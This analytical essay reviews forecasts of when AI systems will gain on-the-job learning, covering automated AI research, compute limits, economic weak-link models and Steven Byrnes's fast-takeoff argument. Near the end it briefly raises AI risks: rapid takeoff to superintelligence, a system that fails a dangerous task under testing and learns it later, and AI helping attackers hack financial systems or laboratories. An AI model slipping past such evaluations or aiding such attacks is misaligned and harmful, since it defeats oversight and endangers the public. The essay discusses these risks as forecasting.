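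Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why language models did not use their vast knowledge to connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. They now do so routinely in mathematics, where a wrong proof can be rejected and the system can try again. Patel argues that the same combination of persistence and wide knowledge is useful in AI research, because a proposed training method either produces a better model or does not.

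Sholto Douglas gives the Transformer as an example. Before its inventors published it in 2017, many researchers already knew about attention, a technique for passing information between distant parts of a text, and saw that it could make training easier to divide among many chips. Douglas thinks someone could have combined these ideas two years earlier. If he is right, an AI system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have saved those two years.

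The example also relies on hindsight. Someone in 2015 could see many promising pieces, most of which led nowhere, and could not know which to combine. An automated researcher would have to try many of them, so the resources each trial requires matter as much as the system's persistence.

Patel also cites evidence that AI companies already use their models heavily for research. At OpenAI, among the tenth of researchers who used AI most, use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The argument relies more on METR's estimate because these figures measure how much work the companies give to AI rather than how much better the resulting models are.

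In his answers to critics, Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that it is wrong to conclude that GPT-6 can do all white-collar work. But he claims that narrow progress in AI research leads to general progress. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, although it is still narrow by human standards. He thinks that if automated researchers made that much progress in a single year, systems as generally capable as people would arrive within a year of a successor such as GPT-7 or GPT-8.

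In this argument, the automated researcher works around the gap long enough to close it. Patel's 2025 case for delay assumed that AI would not greatly speed up the search for a solution. He has since dropped that assumption, but he still holds the same view of what current models lack.

### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure the automated researcher can improve, and build the data and practice tasks behind it. She argues that a model will exploit any flaw in the result. In her view, this is most of the work of building AGI, so a system that excels at raising scores would still leave most of the work to people.

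Patel replies that good measures already exist. One is prediction error on unseen text, which the first stage of training tries to reduce. Others would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that improvements found on one measure tend to carry over to others. For example, the Transformer's inventors were trying to beat the best translation systems, and researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

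The video game example supports Patel's argument less than he suggests. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to testing it, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored almost perfectly on them, yet Patel still would not hire it as an editor. The measure looked like a good stand-in for learning on the job, but it leaves out much of that ability, as Wu would predict.

Patel's answer about data is stronger. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text more carefully and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

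But the comparison covers general text, which is plentiful. Data for learning on the job would have to record what an employee tried, how the employer reacted and what the employee did differently the next time. Filtering existing data can't supply these details if nobody wrote them down.

Wu's objection therefore applies more to some parts of continual learning than to others. Automated research should help a great deal with the parts that are easy to score, such as reducing forgetting, and less with learning an employer's taste, which is harder to score.

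### Asking questions and having ideas

Toby Ord distinguishes proving a result from asking a powerful question. If AI systems can only answer questions that people pose, people will still set the direction of AI research, and their pace will limit how fast it advances.

Patel replies that mathematicians and AI companies value different things. Mathematicians value a new concept, such as a group or a coordinate grid, far more than the answer to any particular puzzle, and often care about the puzzle only because it might lead to a concept. AI companies care whether a method works. He argues that deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory, so working through a long list of possible improvements would be much more valuable there than working through conjectures is in mathematics.

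This is convincing for research with a fixed target. Continual learning largely has one, because researchers have been able to state since 1989 that a network should learn a second task without losing the first. Ord's point would matter more if that target turned out to be wrong. Perhaps the useful question is how an agent should decide what is worth remembering. In that case, decades of attempts to prevent forgetting might not answer it, however fast AI could repeat them.

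Nathan Lambert distinguishes engineering from new ideas, and expects superhuman engineering but not a dramatically different kind of model. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. This finding and Epoch AI's November test of models on its staff's work both fit Lambert's view of the present.

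Faster engineering can still lead to new ideas sooner. If researchers have a hundred ideas for continual learning and time to test only five, faster implementation lets them test the rest, as one of Anthropic's researchers described. Lambert's view implies a long wait only if the right idea is not among the hundred, and nobody can know that in advance. Patel's Transformer example suggests that all the pieces of an idea sometimes exist for years before anyone combines them.

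Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of an explosion of AI progress before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If full automation would quickly follow such an explosion, his figures imply that the chance of full automation is about 10 percent a year until 2029 and about 4 percent a year from then until 2040. That would make sense for someone who thinks the feedback from AI research will either take off soon or run into obstacles that last much longer.

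Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree widely, but the same evidence could change either one's view. If the pace at several companies doubles again in 2027, with no new training method to explain it, Erdil's 20 percent will look too low. If the pace stays near its present level for two years, the forecasts of an SAR in 2027 will have been wrong, and a constant pace will look like the better assumption.

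### Computing power for experiments

A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even if AI becomes very good at research. An automated researcher can write an experiment in seconds, but running it may occupy thousands of chips for a week. A company with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips has to leave most of the ideas untested.

How soon this limit matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If waiting for computing power took up half of each research cycle, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. That limit is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that progress is already two to three times as fast as normal. If waiting took up only a fifth of the cycle, the pace could approach five times normal.

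*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) draws much the same conclusion. Tom Davidson, whose earlier estimates from long waits had made early AGI look unlikely, divides the feedback into three stages: a better model does more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces a better model. He revised the first stage sharply upward because a moderate improvement in models had brought a big increase in labour. He revised the second only slightly. A doubling of progress without extra chips rules out economists' strongest claims that computing power would hold AI back, but he had always found it more plausible that this limit would take effect later.

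The revision still partly applies for people who doubt AI's role. Davidson argues that if AI contributed little to Anthropic's acceleration, each unit of ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than he had thought. That would strengthen the third stage instead of the first.

He adds that some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. Researchers cannot find or test these on small models, so they have to wait for bigger data centres no matter how fast they think. If continual learning works this way, automated research will do much less to make it arrive sooner. METR did report seeing no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.

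A limit on chips causes little delay if the gap is fairly small. Suppose the pace of research starts 2027 at 1.7 times normal and doubles every year, but cannot exceed three times normal. A gap of seven research-years then closes in January 2029, four months later than with no limit. A gap of 14 research-years closes in May 2031 instead of August 2029. Even a fairly severe shortage of computing power would therefore barely weaken Kokotajlo's reply to Patel, unless continual learning is much harder than Patel thought.

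### Gaps that need time in the world

Faster research weakens a bottleneck most when researchers can quickly tell whether an idea has worked. With catastrophic forgetting, for example, a company can train a small network on one skill and then another, and measure the same day how much of the first skill remains. Reliable computer use is nearly as well suited to faster research, because AI agents can build imitation websites to practise on, which would help make up for the shortage of recorded examples.

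AI shortens a gap less if closing it requires information that can only come from the real world. Suppose that two of the five and a half research-years left at the end of 2026 are spent waiting for results after the other work is done. If the pace of the other work doubles every year but the waiting doesn't speed up, the gap closes in April 2030, instead of September 2028 if the waiting sped up too. Even infinitely fast researchers could not close it before January 2029.

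Patel's video editor example partly fits this pattern, because it takes six months to find out what an assistant has learned in six months. A company can run a thousand such trials at once to get a more reliable result, but it still has to wait six months. It could also give a model six months of an editor's old drafts and the employer's comments in an afternoon. That would help with facts and habits, but the records cannot show how the employer would have reacted to a cut the editor never made.

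Robotics may take even longer. If robots have to collect experience in a thousand homes, somebody has to build the robots and put them there. Automated research would still shorten the wait, because better algorithms could reduce the number of homes and simulations might replace some of them. Strategic judgement is probably the slowest case, because a decision's results may take years to appear. An AI system could learn from past decisions, but it would have trouble finding out whether its own unusual advice was good.

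These delays affect some milestones much more than others. A Superhuman AI Researcher works mostly on a company's own computers and gets many of its results within days. An AI that does all white-collar work also has to satisfy employers whose standards become clear only over months. Patel expects the first to lead to the second within about a year, but two consecutive rounds of six-month trials would fill that year.

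## Whether closing the last gap would have a larger effect

Faster research changes when the last gap closes. The claim that closing it would have a larger effect is about what happens once it closes, and people who expect this can mean quite different things by "larger".

If AI systems become able to learn on the job in 2032, a "larger" effect could mean three things. The jump might be larger, meaning that the world changes more that year than it would have in 2027 if the ability had arrived then. The final level might be higher, meaning that AI does more in 2040 than it would have if the ability had never been missing. Or a forecaster might have learned that the ability is more powerful than they had assumed, whenever it arrives. Patel's complaint that people imagine AGI as more of the current models is mostly about this third meaning.

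A delay by itself supports only the claim about the jump. Two simple models from economics show why.

### How one weak ability holds back the others

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which a mistake in one task can ruin the whole product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because seals called O-rings failed in the cold. In the model, a worker's skill at a task is the share of the product's value that remains, on average, after the worker performs it, and output is proportional to all the skills multiplied together. Adding workers to a task cannot make up for poor skill. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

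Suppose an AI system does a job with ten tasks, preserving 99 percent of the value in each of nine tasks but only 20 percent in the tenth, which depends on knowing the employer. If these shares multiply, the system achieves about 18 percent of the possible output. Raising the tenth task to 99 percent brings the total to about 90 percent, a gain of 72 percentage points. If the system had preserved only 80 percent of the value in each of the other nine tasks, the same improvement would have added about 11 points. The improvement adds more output when the other abilities are good, although output rises about fivefold in both cases.

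In a constant-elasticity production function, even the proportional gain depends on the other abilities. The function has a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For two equally important abilities, a and b, it is:

Output = [½ a^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ b^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ is one half, this simplifies to the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b), which stays close to the smaller of a and b. Here a stands for learning on the job and b for everything else AI can do. The scale is invented, since nobody has measured abilities in such units.

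| Level of the other abilities | Output while learning is at 1 | Output once learning catches up | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 2.0 | 100 | About 50 times |

Suppose the other abilities reach 10 in 2027 and 100 in 2032. If the learning gap closes in 2027, output jumps to 10 and then climbs to 100 by 2032. If it closes in 2032, output stays near 2 until then and jumps to 100. Closing the gap later produces a much larger jump, but output reaches the same level in 2032 either way and is lower for the five years before. The improvements in other abilities that have little effect while the gap remains are an overhang.

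The final level could even be lower after a delay. While output is stuck near 2, companies earn less from AI and have less to spend on improving it, so the other abilities might not reach 100 by 2032. Relatedly, Vladimir Nesov suggested that continual learning could help fund larger training systems. A delay would raise the final level only if it produced something of lasting use, such as a workaround that companies would not otherwise have developed.

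The arithmetic also gives no evidence that learning on the job is more powerful than a forecaster had assumed. Evidence for that would have to come from what a system with this ability could do, and it would raise the forecast effect even if the ability were expected next year. The expected effect by a particular date would rise only if the larger effect outweighed any lower chance of the ability arriving by then.

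The size of the jump depends heavily on σ. With learning at 1 and everything else at 100, the results are:

| σ | Output before the gap closes | Jump when learning reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 74 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | About 50 times |
| 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 | 3.3 times |

A high σ means that AI systems have good workarounds. Someone who thinks notes and frequent retraining can largely replace human-like learning should expect the gap to cause little delay and a modest jump when it closes. If there is no substitute, both the delay and the jump should be larger. This is a good reason for the claims about delay and size to appear together, although it concerns only the jump.

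Progress during the wait is some evidence of which view is right. Raising the other abilities from 10 to 100 increases output by only 9 percent if σ is 0.5, but multiplies it by seven if σ is 2. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026 without human-like learning, which would be surprising if σ were very low. But learning on the job may have improved somewhat, and revenue also depends on prices and the number of customers.

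### When another ability is still missing

If a third ability, such as judging which work is worth doing, is also stuck at 1 and everything else is at 100, closing the learning gap raises the harmonic mean of the three from about 1.5 to 2.9. Output only about doubles because poor judgement still limits the use of the other abilities. Most of the overhang remains, and closing the next gap could release it. In December 2025, Patel expected to find further gaps of this kind.

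Learning may be an unusual ability, however, because it can improve others. If the system could learn good judgement by working, closing the first gap would eventually close the second as well. Output would then rise from 1.5 to 100, a factor of about 67. Patel's view that a human-like learner would largely solve robotics also implies that closing the learning gap would help close others.

It is uncertain whether judgement would follow in this way. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models preferred their own work to better work by people. A system that cannot tell when it has done badly may learn the wrong lessons from experience, and more experience would then make it worse. Judgement may therefore have to improve before learning on the job helps much.

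The effect also depends on where in a job the missing ability is needed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of interdependent steps. In this model, the gains from automation depend on how many steps AI can do and whether those steps are next to each other. Suppose AI can do every step of a ten-step job except the fifth. A person has to take over the work, understand it, do that step and hand it back. Once AI can do the fifth step too, the employer saves that step and the two handovers. If people also did the fourth and sixth steps, automating the fifth alone would save that step but add two more handovers.

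Demirer and colleagues found that existing automation fits this pattern, since AI was more likely to carry out a step when it also carried out neighbouring steps. Their model also implies that the returns to better AI can fall before they rise. Disappointing results in the first year after an advance in learning would therefore be weak evidence that closing the rest of the gap would have little effect.

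### Computing power already in place

An overhang can consist of chips as well as abilities. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates how fast "effective" computing power has grown, counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much hardware, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need about a third of the computation for the same result. Together, these changes multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

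If the number of copies of a given system that companies can run grows tenfold a year, a three-year delay would let them run a thousand times as many on the day the gap closed. That probably overstates the increase for a new kind of learning, because improvements to today's algorithms might not carry over to it. Hardware and spending alone would multiply the number by 3.75 a year, or about 50 over three years. If spending then slows, as Patel expected after 2030, each further year of delay would add less.

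In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt roughly estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. He expected companies soon to use 10^27 in a single training run, enough for more than 3,000 human lifetimes. If researchers matched the best people's ability to learn from limited experience, using no more computation than a brain does, companies could produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately with the chips they already had.

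Greenblatt expected the gap to close differently, with early systems either learning less from each experience than people do or using far more computation on it. If they needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain, the 3,000 lifetimes would shrink to about three. Companies would have to reserve the method for their most valuable work, and its effect would grow only as fast as they could build chips or reduce the cost. Genewein and colleagues add that more advanced AI may need much more computation in general, and that companies may use much of the new capacity for research instead of running models for customers.

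The overhang in chips therefore depends on the method that closes the last gap, which nobody has found yet. Forecasters can estimate how many data centres will exist in 2032, but without knowing the method they can't estimate how many AI employees those data centres could run.

### What copies could learn together

Pooled learning could make the effect large even without an overhang. In an arrangement Beren Millidge suggested to Patel, specialised agents would do different jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model. The central model would train on these lessons in batches, and new agents would start with the combined knowledge.

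Suppose an important lesson comes up once in 10,000 working days. A person who works for 40 years has about a 63 percent chance of encountering it. Ten thousand copies of an AI system together have the same chance on their first day, and a million copies would encounter it about a hundred times a day. A new copy could soon know things that only some people learn in a whole career.

The same numbers show why Patel expected the gains to diminish. Once the central model has learned this lesson, more copies help only with rarer lessons, and a situation that almost never arises is usually not worth much preparation. Fields such as aviation are exceptions, because a rare event there can be a disaster.

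Collecting experience is also easier than learning from it. Doom Debates' *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* gives the example of a school pupil, who would not become a great scientist by reading the raw notebooks of a million graduate students. People first have to turn the notes into papers, textbooks and exercises. In Millidge's arrangement, the central model would have to do this work. If it did the work badly, it might learn little more from a million agents than from a thousand.

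Patel's argument also contains a tension. He thinks AI needs continual learning because so much of a job is specific to one firm, such as how one laboratory prepares its slides. But these lessons are the least useful to copies working elsewhere, and a firm may not allow an AI company to share them. General lessons, such as how to find out quickly what a new employer wants, are much better suited to sharing, but AI companies can also teach them more easily in ordinary training, before a model starts work.

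Competition is a separate limit, which restrains one company's lead rather than the total effect. Patel recalled that people had expected chatbot users and AI-generated training data to give the leading company a self-reinforcing advantage, but neither had done much to reduce competition. If several companies soon had similar learners, the combined effect could be just as large, with the gains more widely shared.

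### Whether the ability would improve gradually

The example in which learning goes straight from 1 to 100 leaves out early versions. If learning instead doubled every year while everything else stayed at 100, output under the harmonic mean would be 2.0, 3.9, 7.7, 14.8, 27.6, 48.5 and 78 in successive years. The total gain is almost as large, but it takes six years. If learning doubled every month, the same gain would take six months. A large overhang therefore doesn't make the change sudden unless the missing ability also improves quickly.

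Patel expected companies to release broken early versions of human-like learning well before they had the full ability. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that an entirely different learning algorithm would arrive late and then improve with very little warning. He does not think language models will reach superintelligence, and expects researchers to find an algorithm more like the human brain's, probably between 2030 and 2050.

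His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it uses more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body, so he infers that the algorithm cannot be extremely complicated. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets.

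Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. Byrnes expects an algorithm that has to build its understanding from scratch to look unimpressive until it can do things that language models cannot. He estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that *AI 2027* implies.

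Developers could almost immediately make the system larger and faster, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. They would also have about 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult about details of the brain's design. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a human-level system. If so, the world already has far more chips than such a system would need.

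Byrnes also challenges people who expect slow progress to name what would cause it. On their view, something must remain hard enough to prevent superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, but not so hard that it prevents impressive earlier results. If every known ingredient is easy to add, none of them can be the obstacle. In terms of the three-ability example, Byrnes expects no next bottleneck, because one learning algorithm would acquire all the remaining abilities.

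Critics of the post suggested that efficiency would be the obstacle. They said an early version of the algorithm might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain, and researchers would take years to reduce that. They added that researchers could combine the algorithm with language models, so that its benefits appeared earlier and more gradually. Another critic argued that evolution built the brain through small changes, so many of its components should be useful before the whole algorithm is complete. Byrnes replied that the components might be useful without being impressive, because language models could already do as much by other means.

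Byrnes's claim about the graphics card is one of his weaker ones. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* noted that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing even one byte for each would take thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. The comparison between a connection and a stored number is very rough, but Byrnes supports his claim only with a guess based on his views of what the brain computes.

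Events have also gone against his expectation that language models would remain an ordinary research aid, like a search engine. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. If language models can do much of the search for a new algorithm, the algorithm may arrive sooner than he expected, in a world that AI has already changed considerably. His argument that such an algorithm would improve quickly could still be right, and it deserves some weight in a forecast. But the critics' point about efficiency makes a transition of several years at least as plausible as one of several months.

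### Weak links in the economy

Even if a company closed every gap in its AI systems, the economy it sold them to would still have other bottlenecks. Charles Jones, an economist quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), observes that an office computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

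Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the constant-elasticity function to all the tasks in an economy. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of GDP at which machines become infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
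|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all paid labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 1 percent, or 2 percent if σ were 0.5. For the middle row, their rough case for AI that does all cognitive work, they estimate a gain of 18 percent. That level of capability is close to the milestone in Patel's 2032 bet, though he expected a far larger effect. Tasks that only people could do, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused patient at night, would hold back the rest of the economy.

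But the gain in the formula grows without limit as s approaches 100 percent. When σ is 0.3, automating the first 95 percent of the economy yields less than a fourfold gain, and any further gain comes from the last 5 percent. The model therefore supports an enormous effect from closing the last gap, but it also implies that forecasters will overestimate the effect of closing any gap that only looks like the last.

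The table leaves out growth over time. In a fuller model, machines also help produce new ideas, which lead to better machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases based on past automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than with steady growth. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task.

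In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at about 4 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people remain necessary for some essential tasks. Infinite incomes are impossible in a real economy, but the result shows how abruptly the model changes once the last weak links disappear.

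These results rely on some uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at particular tasks. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points. They also describe their numbers as preliminary.

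A deeper problem is that past automation required separate machines for separate tasks. If one AI system could learn almost any task, many weak links could disappear together, and the historical record would be a poor guide to the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses, mainly because it assumes earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders to how seriously each group takes weak links.

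Slow adoption might also limit the effect, although Patel dismisses this for AI that is as capable as people. He argues that such a system would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could start another copy of a system that already worked well instead of risking a bad hire. He cites Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who join a new economy almost at once.

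That comparison works better for some jobs than for others. A foreign programmer may start work within weeks, while a foreign doctor can spend years obtaining a licence. Governments may treat AI more like the doctor. Patel's argument is also about systems with no important gaps left. A firm that still needs people to supply judgement or take responsibility would have to reorganise its work around those people. Adoption would probably be quick where AI can replace a whole worker and slower where it can do only part of the job.

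### Signs to look for and time to prepare

These views lead to different expectations about what people would observe.

| View | Before the gap closes | While it is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Patel in 2025 | Companies sell weak early versions of continual learning | AI workers improve with months of use, and competitors soon copy each advance |
| Byrnes | The new algorithm appears in obscure research, with few commercial uses | One small group goes from modest results to superintelligence within two years, perhaps before selling anything |
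| Jones and Tonetti | Growth rises slowly | Work that AI can do becomes very cheap, and spending shifts to work that still needs people |

Agents with memory files are now ordinary products, and they fit the early part of Patel's account best. They do not rule out Byrnes's account, because he expects almost no visible signs beforehand. That also makes his view hard to test until it is too late to matter.

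Pay can also indicate which ability is the bottleneck. In the harmonic-mean example with abilities at 1 and 100, whoever supplied the weak ability would earn about 99 percent of the income in a competitive market. If learning on the job is the main bottleneck, people with years of knowledge about a particular employer should become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of their work. If AI then learned to replace that knowledge, and their pay fell while pay for good judgement rose, judgement would probably be the next bottleneck.

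A delay gives society more years to prepare, but it may leave people less experienced with powerful AI when the gap closes. In the first example, if the gap closes in 2027, output climbs from 10 to 100 over five years. If it closes in 2032, people have five years of little change, and then output jumps straight to 100. The extra years are useful for work that does not require seeing the finished system, such as writing laws or strengthening computer security, but less useful for discovering how such systems fail.

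One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* hoped that AI systems would learn badly before they learned well, because watching a system improve itself would make people take the matter seriously. Byrnes doubts people will have much time to watch. He thinks even a deliberate slowdown would add months at most, because so many groups could afford to train the new kind of system. He also warns that testing would be harder, since a system that failed a dangerous task during a test might learn to do it later. If he is right, people will have to do most of their preparation while the new algorithm still looks unimportant.

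Some dangers do not depend on closing the last gap. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward. AI has to take over the vast majority of tasks to accelerate economic growth, but an attacker may need only one exceptional ability to break one link. A system that is superhuman at software engineering could help somebody hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it could never learn to edit video well.
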